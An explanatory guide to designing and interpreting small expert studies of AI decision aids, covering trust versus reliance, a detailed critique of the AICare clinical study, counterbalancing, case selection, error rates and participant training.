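# Evaluating AI decision aids with small samples of experts: trust ratings, free responses and the limits of the evidence

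## What these studies measure and how one is run

An AI *decision aid* is a system that gives a prediction, recommendation or explanation to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a kidney specialist may see a dialysis patient's estimated risk of dying within a year, along with the laboratory values that raised the estimate, and then decide how closely to monitor the patient. As Lai, Chen and colleagues noted in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), the person can follow or ignore the prediction. Developers often choose this arrangement over full automation in health care, finance and criminal justice, where a failure can do serious harm.

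Because a person makes the final decision, an accurate aid does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, cite an earlier experiment in which a chatbot outperformed physicians on a diagnostic task, but physicians with access to it did no better than those without. To learn how an aid affects decisions, researchers have to test it with people who make such decisions for a living.

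In this research, an *expert* is a professional with the training the decision requires, but researchers set the threshold differently. In the 45 medical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, researchers typically used years of experience or level of training, so a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) could count as an expert compared with a medical student but as a non-expert compared with a subspecialist.

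### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of *trust* from the automation researchers Lee and See: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. *Reliance* is what a person does with the aid's advice, and researchers measure it from the person's decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that trust is a broad impression of a system, while reliance varies from case to case.

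High reliance is good only if the advice is good. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting right advice is *under-reliance*. In an invented example, an aid gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, eight right and two wrong. One doctor accepts all ten and so over-relies twice. Another rejects both wrong recommendations but also two of the right ones, and so under-relies twice. Both doctors decide eight of the ten cases correctly, so their accuracy scores would not distinguish them.

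Professionals make both kinds of error. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) found that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human. Küper and colleagues had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions before and after seeing an aid's advice, and these dermatologists mostly erred by not following correct advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, about 10%. They kept a right first answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases, about 86%.

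A trust score does not establish reliance, because people can trust a source without relying on it and occasionally rely on one they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who could take their questions to human teaching assistants or to an AI system. The students thought highly of the teaching assistants' knowledge but still avoided them; one did not want to "bother them". Their reluctance was social, so raising their trust in the teaching assistants would not have changed it.

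*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study of 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant judged 21 short fictional patient cases, each with an AI recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). These figures combine all participants, so they do not prove that any one person noticed an error and accepted it anyway. They do show that lower average trust does not guarantee that people will reject bad advice. People may accept a wrong recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check.

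*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affect how far people rely on an AI system but not how far they trust it. A study that collects only trust ratings would miss this change in reliance. Yet only five of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

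### Why the samples are small

Studies with experts tend to be small. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 evaluations of medical-imaging aids and found a median of ten clinicians per evaluation. One reason is that few people qualify. A hospital department may have only a handful of specialists who make the decision being studied, and some of them will be on call, on leave or not interested.

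Clinicians' time is also expensive. One-to-one sessions of 60 to 75 minutes with 16 clinicians take 16 to 20 hours of clinical time and as many hours of the researcher's. Lay people are far easier to find. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). The average sample across the 22 experiments was about 309 people. One-to-one sessions with that many clinicians would take more than 300 hours.

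Finally, the aid is often an early prototype. Its developers want to know which charts confuse people and which sentences sound wrong to a doctor so they can fix them. A large trial at that stage would test a version the developers will soon replace.

### One study from start to finish: AICare

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind on AICare, a web-based aid that estimates risk from a patient's records over successive visits. In nephrology (kidney medicine), it estimates a long-term dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year. In obstetrics, it estimates the risk that a woman pregnant with twins will give birth before 37 weeks. The main screen shows a curve of the patient's risk over time, a list of the factors behind the latest estimate, and a short written recommendation from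 a large language model. Another view compares the patient with others. The developers worked on AICare with senior clinicians for six years, and the participating hospitals already use it.

Sixteen clinicians took part. Eight worked in nephrology at a regional hospital in Xuzhou. The other eight, five in nephrology and three in obstetrics, worked at Peking University Third Hospital, a top-tier national hospital in Beijing. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and paid them for their time. The group ranged from medical students to chief physicians with more than 20 years of experience and included two nurses. Four more clinicians gave interviews but did not take part in the main experiment.

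The study used a *within-subjects* design, in which each clinician worked both with and without the aid and served as their own comparison. Without the aid, clinicians saw a static summary of the same patient records, with no predictions or interactive charts. The researchers assigned the order at random; nine clinicians began with AICare and seven without it. Each clinician reviewed ten cases drawn from real, anonymised records not used to train the model. The researchers knew the outcome of each case but did not tell the clinicians. They deliberately included some cases that the model had got wrong, so that clinicians would have something to disagree with.

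The list below gives the steps of the session, with a running total in minutes of the approximate durations that Zhu and colleagues give for each step. They put the whole session at 60 to 75 minutes.

| Minutes | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Introduction | The researcher explained the purpose and obtained written consent. The clinician filled in a form on role, experience and familiarity with AI. |
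| 5–15 | Tutorial | The researcher followed a script and demonstrated AICare on a sample case, with a warning that its outputs are probabilistic and can be wrong. |
| 15–55 | Ten cases | The clinician judged five cases with the aid and five without it, and filled in a workload form after each block of five. |
| 55–65 | Questionnaires | The clinician rated the usability of AICare, trust in it, and the usefulness of its four parts. |
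| 65–80 | Interview | Nine of the 16 clinicians talked about trust, usability, daily work and moments of disagreement with the aid. |

After each case, the clinician chose one of four risk bands (0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or 75–100%) and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They also ticked the features that had mattered most, such as albumin or blood pressure. The form had no open question about how they had reached the decision. In the AICare block, clinicians saw the aid's estimate from the start, which is called a *one-step workflow*. In a *two-step workflow*, they would have recorded their own judgement before seeing the estimate.

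The workload form was the NASA Task Load Index, on which clinicians rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The researchers averaged the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100. They measured trust with a 12-item Likert scale. A *Likert item* is a single statement that people rate on ordered response options, and a *Likert scale* combines several such items into one score. The statements included "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", each rated from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the answers to the negative statements and averaged all 12 items, which gave one end-of-session trust score per clinician.

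### What the researchers found

| Measure | Clinicians | With AICare | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 16 | 5.18 (SD 0.78) | not applicable | – |
| Workload (0–100) | 16 | 41.6 | 47.5 | .023 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 16 | 3.71 | 3.29 | .018 |
| Correct risk assessments | 8 | 72.5% | 62.5% | .619 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 118 | 113 | .774 |

The standard deviation (SD) describes how widely individual scores spread around the average. The *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the aid had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *p* is below .05. Clinicians reported a significantly lower workload and significantly more confidence in their answers with AICare, but they were not significantly faster or more accurate.

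The trust score of 5.18 is above the scale's midpoint of 4, but there is nothing to compare it with, because the clinicians didn't rate their trust in the static summary, or their trust in AICare before using it. Clinicians who started with the aid and those who started without it had almost identical averages, 5.19 and 5.18. They were less positive about the interface, giving it an average usability score of 63.9 out of 100, which Zhu and colleagues call marginally acceptable. Several found the risk curve messy when it showed more than one indicator.

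The accuracy figures come from the Xuzhou clinicians only, because the researchers judged that the other groups did not allow a valid comparison. They counted the two lower risk bands as a prediction of survival and the two upper bands as a prediction of death, then compared these predictions with the patients' outcomes. Eight clinicians judged five cases each per condition, for a total of 40 decisions, so 72.5% is 29 correct decisions and 62.5% is 25, a difference of four. AICare alone was right on 80% of the ten test cases, so clinicians who copied its estimates would have got about 32 of 40 right.

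The 80% figure needs some care. Zhu and colleagues report that the model caught 66.7% of the deaths and correctly cleared 85.7% of the survivors. With ten cases, those percentages are possible only if three patients died and seven lived. Their list of study cases gives those numbers for the Beijing nephrology group but five deaths and five survivals for Xuzhou, so the percentages cannot describe the ten cases listed for Xuzhou.

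Two researchers coded the interview transcripts independently and then merged their codes into themes. A *code* is a short label for a piece of text, and a *theme* is a pattern of shared meaning across many coded pieces. Their main theme about trust is that clinicians build it through verification. A chief physician in Xuzhou described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison" in which she could see whether her own thinking agreed with the data. An attending physician there said her trust increased because she could click on any point of the curve and see the laboratory values behind it. She usually watched albumin and potassium, and she said AICare had opened up her thinking by giving weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone.

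Checking AICare's output could also destroy trust in it. Its written recommendation for one patient mentioned digestive disease although the record had a zero in that field, and the chief physician in Xuzhou called such contradictions fatal. A chief physician in Beijing lost trust when AICare's ranking of cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, contradicted what she knew. A resident noted that the aid had no access to signs such as swelling or a change in a patient's mental state.

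These accounts are specific, and they explain why the same display won over one doctor and put off another, which an average of 5.18 cannot. But they describe what people remember doing, and they come from the nine participants who agreed to an interview, only one of whom belonged to the Beijing nephrology group. The results section also quotes a second member of that group, a resident with a "natural sense of trust" in the aid, but the participant table lists this resident as not interviewed.

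### Three junior clinicians

Zhu and colleagues describe two styles of use. Senior clinicians, they say, practised "adversarial verification", testing the aid's logic against the data, while juniors used the aid as a "scaffold" to organise their analysis. The evidence comes from interviews and from screen recordings of 12 clinicians, nine senior and three junior. Seniors hovered over points on the risk curve 2.13 times on average and juniors 0.60 times (p < .001). Hovering is only a proxy for checking, though, because someone who cannot read a crowded chart will also move the cursor around it. One of the senior physicians who complained of clutter also spent a long time on the charts.

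The most worrying result in the study also comes from the three juniors. With the aid, their accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.0% and their average time per case fell by about a third, from 111 to 75 seconds. The five seniors in Xuzhou became more accurate with it, rising from 56% to 80%. One would expect over-reliance to make clinicians faster and less accurate, and Zhu and colleagues warn that juniors may come to accept the aid's output passively. But the juniors' drop in accuracy amounts to two answers, from 11 correct out of 15 to 9, and neither the change in accuracy (p = .580) nor the change in time (p = .130) is statistically significant.

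It is unclear who these juniors were. The researchers define a junior clinician as someone with five years of experience or less, and their participant table lists only one such person in Xuzhou. Counting the two nurses there as juniors would bring the total to three, but each had 11 to 15 years of experience. The group sizes in the tables also imply that the same three people supplied the junior figures for accuracy, time and hovering, so results that seem to support one another all depend on those people's habits.

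The researchers say that their "modest sample size and reliance on retrospective data" limit how far the statistics generalise, and they call the work an early-stage evaluation. They add that the dense charts sometimes increased the mental load, and that the language model can produce plausible but false statements.

### What the study leaves open

The published results do not show whether the clinicians' trust matched their behaviour, because they do not include how often clinicians agreed with AICare or how often they followed it when it was wrong. It is also impossible to count how often clinicians changed their minds, because the one-step workflow did not include recording a first judgement. The seniors' 80% accuracy equals the figure that Zhu and colleagues report for AICare alone, so it could come from five doctors who checked everything or from five who copied every estimate. If the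 aid was wrong on two cases in ten, the eight Xuzhou clinicians met only about eight wrong estimates between them, which leaves very few chances to observe over-reliance.

Other clinicians might also have responded differently. Average trust was 5.54 in Xuzhou, 5.07 in Beijing nephrology and 4.42 in obstetrics. Obstetricians may be more sceptical as a profession, the aid may serve them less well, or the low score may reflect only the three people who took part. The obstetric model did perform worse in validation, where it ranked a patient with the bad outcome above a patient without it about 74% of the time, against 90% for the nephrology model. It is also unclear how familiar participants were with the aid. The hospitals already used AICare, but the interview guide included a prompt to imagine that the participant's department would introduce it tomorrow, and five of the 16 participants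 said they had never used an AI decision aid at work. Recruitment through professional contacts may have favoured people who already viewed the project positively.

Zhu and colleagues report that confidence rose significantly while accuracy did not, and they treat the rise as a benefit of being able to check the evidence. But a doctor who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be worse off, because doubt prompts people to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The two results also come from different groups, confidence from all 16 clinicians and accuracy from only eight. Among those eight, confidence rose from 3.63 to 3.90 (p = .052) and accuracy rose by ten percentage points, but eight people are too few to distinguish such a gain from no gain. The researchers collected a confidence rating for every case, so they could check whether clinicians were more confident in their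 right answers than in their wrong ones, both with and without the aid.

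## Choosing the comparison, the cases and the experts

Zhu and colleagues determined most of what the AICare study could show when they chose what to compare the aid with, which patients to include and whom to invite. Researchers should base these choices on the claim they hope to support.

| Claim | Comparison | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can use the aid | None | Typical cases, plus a few with messy or missing data |
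| Experts trust the aid | Ratings from before use, or of another version | Right and wrong advice in about the usual proportion |
| Experts rely on the aid appropriately | What the expert would have decided without the advice | Known answers, with enough right and enough wrong advice |
| The aid improves decisions | Decisions without the aid, by the same or similar experts | Known answers, in a mix like that of daily work |

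Claims about usability are the easiest to support because a study can find faults without a control group. For example, if four out of five specialists cannot find the latest blood pressure reading, the screen has a fault.

To support a claim about trust, a study needs a second rating for comparison and a task in which participants have something at stake. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found 12 studies in which participants had nothing to lose. In their view, such studies risk measuring confidence rather than trust. Experts who judge old, anonymised records cannot harm a patient, so researchers have to ask them to treat each record as a real case and should check afterwards how real the cases felt.

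To show that experts rely on an aid appropriately, researchers need to know the right answer and what each expert would have decided alone. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia after seeing an aid's matching suggestion, the doctor may have followed the advice or may have thought so all along. Researchers can find out by recording the doctor's diagnosis before and after showing the advice, or by giving the same case to colleagues who never see it.

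To claim that an aid improves decisions, a study always needs to compare them with decisions made without it, because 80% accuracy with the aid is no improvement if the same experts reach 80% on their own. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, explains in its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) that US rules require makers of certain software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images to show that it improves the performance of the people reading the images.

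### The same experts or separate groups

Experts differ widely in skill. One specialist may get nine cases in ten right unaided and another only five. These differences largely cancel out in a within-subjects design, but they can skew a comparison between separate groups. Suppose researchers split five senior and five junior doctors at random into two groups of five. In 52 of the 252 possible splits, about one in five, at least four of the seniors land in the same group. Randomizing seniors and juniors separately prevents this, though doctors of the same rank may still differ in skill.

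Separate groups make sense when experience in one condition would bias responses in the next. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment on course advice for students in which each participant saw only one version of the service. The researchers chose this design because people adjust their trust to the performance they have already seen.

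A study can also combine the two designs. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat nine patients with acute respiratory failure. Everyone judged the first three cases without the aid. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the aid's predictions, while 134 used a version that withheld predictions likely to be wrong. Each clinician therefore supplied a baseline, and nobody's opinion of one version affected their use of the other. However, the unaided cases always came first, so any practice or fatigue affected only the aided ones.

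A study with five to twenty experts rarely has enough participants for separate groups, so it will usually need a within-subjects design, in which the order of the conditions must vary.

### Counterbalancing and washout

*Counterbalancing* means giving different participants the conditions in different orders, so that practice and fatigue do not always favour the same condition. When experts see different cases with and without the aid, researchers also have to swap the case sets between conditions for some experts, because one set may be easier.

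In an invented example, experts get 60% of set A right and 70% of set B. They gain five points in their second block through practice, and the aid does not help at all. If everyone judges set A unaided and then set B with the aid, accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a useless aid appears to add 15 points. Four equal groups remove the illusion:

| Group | First block | Second block | Score without aid | Score with aid |
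|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A without aid | Set B with aid | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | Set B without aid | Set A with aid | 70% | 65% |
| 3 | Set A with aid | Set B without aid | 75% | 60% |
| 4 | Set B with aid | Set A without aid | 65% | 70% |
| Average | | | 67.5% | 67.5% |

The groups have to be equal in size, so 12 or 16 experts suit this plan better than ten or 14. It also helps to assign experts at random to a fixed number of places in each group, because tossing a coin for each person can leave the groups uneven.

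Studies that compare several versions of an aid need more orders. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging the work of tutors, had four conditions, and each came first, second, third and last equally often. Four well-chosen orders are enough to put every condition in every position once, so a small study can balance positions even though it has too few experts to use all 24 possible orders.

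Counterbalancing works only if the order effect is equally large in both directions. A doctor who uses AICare first may learn from it to watch sodium and keep doing so in the unaided block, while a doctor who starts unaided has no such lesson to carry into the aided block. The unaided scores then come out too high, and the aid looks less useful than it is. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first blocks, although that splits 16 experts into two groups of eight.

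Some researchers instead show every expert the same cases twice, with and without the aid. This makes both conditions equally difficult, but experts may remember the cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) used this design in a small part of a larger project. The researchers first tested three language models on 234 cases in which Turkish courts had asked a medical board whether an adult needed a guardian. Two forensic specialists then judged 60 of these cases from written summaries. After a *washout*, a break meant to let memories fade, they judged the same 60 cases while seeing a model's recommendation and reasons.

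The specialists changed their first answer in 13.3% of reviews without the aid and 6.7% with it. Aydogan and colleagues call this a preliminary signal of more consistent decisions, but warn that they did not counterbalance the order. People who judge a case for the second time have already settled some of their doubts, so one would expect fewer changes even if the aid did nothing. Fewer changes are not necessarily good either, since an expert who accepts wrong advice at once changes nothing. The researchers did not report whether the specialists agreed with the medical board more often with the aid, which would have been more informative.

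They shuffled the cases between sessions but did not report the length of the break. Vereschak and colleagues mention gaps of two to five days to reduce learning between conditions. That may be too short when the same cases return, because a specialist can remember a striking patient for months. Using different case sets avoids this problem if the researchers swap them as in the table above.

### What the experts see

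The unaided condition also needs an interface. In the AICare study, clinicians without the aid saw a static summary, so any benefit could have come from the interactive charts rather than the predictions. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used the same charts in both conditions. Its 16 participants worked in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling. Each reviewed a year of data on activity, blood pressure, sleep and sitting time for six invented patients, and adjusted a draft exercise plan for each. For three of the patients, participants also saw summaries written by a language model. Each condition included one patient at moderate, one at high and one at very high risk, and the order of the conditions was random.

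| Measure | Charts with AI summaries | Charts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Usability (0–100) | 90.6 | 85.9 |
| Workload (0–100) | 24.5 | 27.4 |
| Confidence in the plan (1–5) | 4.38 | 4.27 |

The differences in usability and workload were not statistically significant. Without the second column, a usability score of 90.6 would look like strong evidence for the summaries, but the charts alone scored almost as high. In interviews, 15 of the 16 participants said that the summaries were valuable. Some described reading the summary first and then using the charts to confirm it, a change in how they worked that the ratings do not capture.

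The same display without the AI is the right baseline for finding out what the AI adds. A hospital deciding whether to replace its current software needs a comparison with that software, even if the two displays look very different.

Researchers must also decide whether to use the real aid. In seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the AI by writing its output themselves. Lai and colleagues point out that this gives full control over accuracy and types of error, but that a real model's behaviour is hard to imitate. Specialists are especially likely to notice the difference, because an invented mistake may be one that no real system would make. A good compromise is to run the real aid beforehand and save its output, so that every expert sees the same advice. This is not guaranteed with a live language model. When Aydogan and colleagues repeated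 their 234 cases after about a month, the models changed their recommendation in 3% to 6% of them.

Researchers can choose whether to tell participants after each case if they were right. Feedback helps participants judge how accurate the aid is and adjust their trust, but it also teaches them the task, so their unaided decisions improve too. Participants in the financial decision experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) received no feedback, because professionals often learn the outcome late or never. Withholding feedback is more realistic for most expert studies, but trust then depends on how convincing the advice looks and how often it matches the expert's own view. If researchers give feedback, they should give it in both conditions.

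### Finding cases with a right answer

Researchers can measure accuracy only if they know the right answer, or *ground truth*, for each case. Sometimes the ground truth is a later event, such as a death or an unpaid loan. Such events don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they can make a sound judgement look wrong. If a doctor gives a patient a 30% risk of dying and the patient dies, the doctor has not necessarily made a mistake.

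In other studies, the ground truth is the judgement of a panel. Jabbour and colleagues had several physicians review the records, and a board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology, judged the guardianship cases. A panel should have at least as much information as the participants and should not see the aid's output. Lai and colleagues add that human judgement is a poor source of ground truth for tasks at which people do little better than chance, such as spotting deceptive reviews.

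Some decisions have no single right answer. Two good therapists could write different exercise plans for the same heart patient, so Pakianathan and colleagues could measure confidence and trust but not accuracy. They found that participants who trusted the summaries more were also more confident in their plans, and suggested that reliance rises with trust. But they did not measure whether participants followed the summaries or whether following them was right.

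The case materials must also contain the facts that decide the answer. Under Article 408 of the Turkish Civil Code, people who cannot manage their affairs because of old age, disability or serious illness may themselves request a guardian. The case summaries did not say whether the person had done so, because the court files did not record it consistently. The models identified at most 30% of these cases correctly and mostly recommended guardianship for mental illness instead. Aydogan and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the models and partly to the missing fact. An expert who followed the wrong recommendation would look over-reliant, even though the summary gave them no sure way to spot the error.

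### Difficulty and the mix of cases

An aid has nothing to improve if experts get every case right on their own, but experts have little basis for rejecting bad advice if the cases are close to guesswork. The best way to check the difficulty is a pilot in which two or three experts, who will not take part in the main study, judge the cases unaided. Asking experts how hard the cases seem is less reliable. Clinicians in the respiratory study made only 62% of treatment decisions correctly without the aid on the cases where its predictions were wrong, yet they rated the difficulty of those cases at 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 4.

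The mix of cases also affects the aid's overall accuracy. ChatGPT-5.2 agreed with the guardianship board in 82.5% of the 234 cases, mainly because two thirds of them involved guardianship for mental illness, where it agreed 97% of the time. It agreed with the board in 91% of cases that needed no guardian, 30% of Article 408 cases and 17% of cases that needed only a legal adviser. In a set with equal numbers of these four outcomes, its accuracy would be about 59%. Researchers who choose cases for variety should therefore report the aid's accuracy on the chosen set alongside its accuracy on the usual mix of cases.

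### How many cases the aid should get wrong

An aid that is 80% accurate gives wrong advice on two cases in ten. If the researchers randomly choose five of those ten cases for an expert to see with the aid, the expert has a 56% chance of getting wrong advice once, a 22% chance of getting it twice and a 22% chance of never getting it. Sixteen experts would get wrong advice about 16 times in total, and three or four of them would never get it.

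The problem grows as aids improve. With an aid that is 95% accurate, an expert would need about 100 aided cases to encounter five errors. At the five to seven minutes per patient allowed in the cardiac study, 100 cases would take more than eight hours. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) used an ultrasound scenario in which the AI was always right. Such a design can show how people respond to correct advice, but not whether they would notice errors.

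Researchers often add cases that the aid gets wrong. Jabbour and colleagues chose three of each clinician's six aided cases because the aid had made at least one mistake on them. When clinicians saw the wrong predictions, their treatment accuracy on those diagnoses was 50%, compared with 62% without the aid. If the cases had reflected the aid's natural error rate, the study would have needed far more of them to detect this harm.

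But those 12 points measure the harm from wrong advice, not the overall effect of the aid. In an invented example, experts are right 70% of the time alone, 90% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. If half the advice in a study is wrong, they score 70% with the aid, the same as alone, and the aid seems useless. If only a fifth of the advice is wrong in daily work, they would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Researchers who add errors should report results separately for right and wrong advice, then weight them by the natural error rate.

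The weighting is valid only if experts treat advice the same way however often it is wrong, which is doubtful. An expert who has caught several mistakes will check later advice more closely. Extra errors are therefore likely to lower trust ratings, reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance compared with daily work. Vereschak and colleagues put the minimum accuracy for studying trust at roughly 60% to 70%, and they expect it to be higher in medicine. Below the minimum, a study is more likely to capture distrust. In the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues, only ten of the 21 recommendations (48%) were right, so its trust ratings are weak evidence about trust in an aid that is usually right. For a study of 16 experts, three errors in each expert's ten aided cases would be a reasonable compromise, because this keeps accuracy at 70% and yields 48 encounters with wrong advice.

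The type and position of the AI's errors also matter. In *AI Knows Best?*, each set of 20 tasks contained three cases in which the AI wrongly rejected a tutor's response and only one in which it wrongly approved one. One example per set is weak evidence for any finding about wrong approvals. The researchers also made the first five suggestions correct so that participants would not lose confidence, which left the AI 73% accurate on the other 15. Early errors can damage trust for a long time, and late ones can weigh too heavily in a final rating. Starting with correct suggestions is reasonable in an experiment on what influences trust, but it inflates the trust score in an evaluation of a particular aid, where a random order for each expert is fairer.

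### Few experts or few cases

The two specialists in the guardianship study made 120 judgements in each condition, and the 16 professionals in the cardiac study made 48. The larger number is not necessarily stronger evidence, because the studies sample different things.

Sixty cases can cover many diagnoses and reveal where an aid tends to fail. But if one of two specialists is inclined to trust computers, half of the judgements reflect that person's habits, and adding another 60 cases would not change this. The specialists' average trust rating of 5.0 out of 7 describes only those two people. Sixteen professionals give a much better idea of how opinions vary, but six invented patients cannot represent everyone who comes to a heart clinic. One participant noticed that a summary had assigned a patient to a stage of high blood pressure although the readings were below the cut-off. With so few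 patients, the study could not show how often such errors occur or how many professionals would miss them.

A developer who wants to find an aid's weak spots can learn a lot from two experts and 60 cases. Researchers need more experts to support a claim about how professionals respond to the aid. They can spread a larger pool of cases across the group, as Jabbour and colleagues did by drawing each clinician's nine cases from a pool of 45. If 16 experts judge ten cases each from a pool of 40, every case can appear four times, twice with the aid and twice without. The analysis has to allow for differences between experts and between cases.

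### Who counts as an expert

Experts in these studies should have relevant training and also make the decision in question at work. A kidney specialist, for example, has medical training but is not an expert on twin pregnancies. Jabbour and colleagues recruited clinicians who treat hospital patients with respiratory failure and might one day use such an aid. Of these clinicians, 95% practised hospital medicine. Years of experience are a cruder test of expertise. Aydogan and colleagues required at least five years, while the cardiac professionals had between two and 20.

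Evaluators still need to record seniority, because it can change how people use advice. According to *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), novices often depend heavily on AI advice, while experts tend to dismiss it even when that makes their decisions worse. In the respiratory study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter.

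Lai and colleagues recommend describing participants' expertise in AI as well as in the subject, since a senior doctor may never have used a prediction model. When the respiratory aid withheld a prediction, clinicians who had never used a decision aid at work missed needed treatments 13 points more often than they did unaided. Among those who had used one, the increase was only two points. But these prior users were also more often male, older and physicians, so prior use may not be the cause. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance, even with 259 participants. A study with 16 cannot separate such influences, but it can list each person's role, years of experience and prior AI use, so that readers can see who produced an unusual result.

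The list should also show who helped build the aid or prepare the cases. None of the participants in the cardiac study had worked on the earlier design. In the guardianship study, two forensic specialists prepared the case summaries and two took part in the test, but Aydogan and colleagues do not say whether they were the same people. If they were, they knew the cases before the first session.

Finally, researchers have to decide how mixed the group should be. Five junior and five senior doctors may reveal a wider range of problems than ten juniors, but any finding about juniors then rests on five people. If the main worry is that juniors will accept bad advice, inviting ten juniors is better.

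## Training participants before the first case

A kidney specialist who joins a study knows the disease but has often never seen the aid. Without training, the first few cases would partly measure how quickly the specialist learns to use it. A short training session should teach the interface, explain the model's training data and accuracy, and show at least one of the model's errors. Participants should then practise on cases that do not appear in the study itself.

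Participants who are not told how accurate the AI is will make their own assumptions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment on physicians and wrong AI suggestions, the researchers did not tell participants whether anyone had tested the system. They later reasoned that participants probably assumed it was validated and free of errors, and may have followed its recommendations for that reason.

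### What experts need to know

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know about the model as a whole, including its strengths, its weaknesses and what its designers had optimised it to do. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

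*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) puts such facts into a table called a human-AI card. The card lists the model's inputs, outputs, training data and objective, the average accuracy of the model and of people working alone, and the model's accuracy on particular kinds of case. The card for an aid that spots traffic lights in blurred road images gave the aid's accuracy as 78% overall but 62% for images with one to four traffic lights. The second figure is more useful during the task because people can use it to decide which images to check more carefully.

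*Misplaced Trust* (2020) recommends giving people a few relevant facts rather than many, so a longer card is not necessarily better. In its experiment, people followed a wrong recommendation even though they could usually do the task alone and had information pointing to very low system confidence.

When researchers have added errors to the case set, the aid's usual accuracy will mislead participants about the study cases. For example, an aid may be right 80% of the time in daily work but only 70% of the time in the study. The researcher can give the 80% figure, say which patients it comes from, and add that the study cases are not a typical sample. This may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, but it is honest and does not reveal how many errors to expect.

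### A ten-minute script

The script below is for an invented aid that predicts whether a hospital patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. All its figures are invented too.

| Minutes | Step | What the researcher says or does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Task | "You will judge ten patients. The final decision is always yours. We are testing the aid, not you." |
| 1–3 | Screen | Shows where to find the prediction, the reasons for it and the patient's record. The participant then finds two laboratory values without help. |
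| 3–5 | Model | "The developers trained it on records from two city hospitals. In 500 later patients it was right about 400. Of those, 100 were over 80 years old, and it was right about only 60 of them. It cannot read the nurses' notes." Hands over a card with these facts. |
| 5–9 | Practice | Gives two cases, one with a right prediction and one with a wrong one. The participant fills in the real study form, then learns the outcome and sees which evidence contradicted the wrong prediction. |
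| 9–10 | Check | Asks three questions about the aid and corrects any misunderstanding. |

The participant should keep the card during the study. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried out written guidelines for spotting fake hotel reviews. All four people who received only the guidelines said there were too many to remember, and participants wanted to look at them while working.

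The researcher should explain that the aid's error in one of the two practice cases is deliberate. Otherwise, participants may infer that the aid fails half the time. Two minutes per case would be enough for an aid like AICare, but not for the exercise plans in the cardiac study. With longer cases like those, it is better to extend the training than to leave out the error.

### What experiments on training have found

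"Training" can mean learning to operate the tool, learning where the model fails, or learning how AI systems in general work and go wrong (*AI literacy*). Most experiments on these kinds of training have used lay people.

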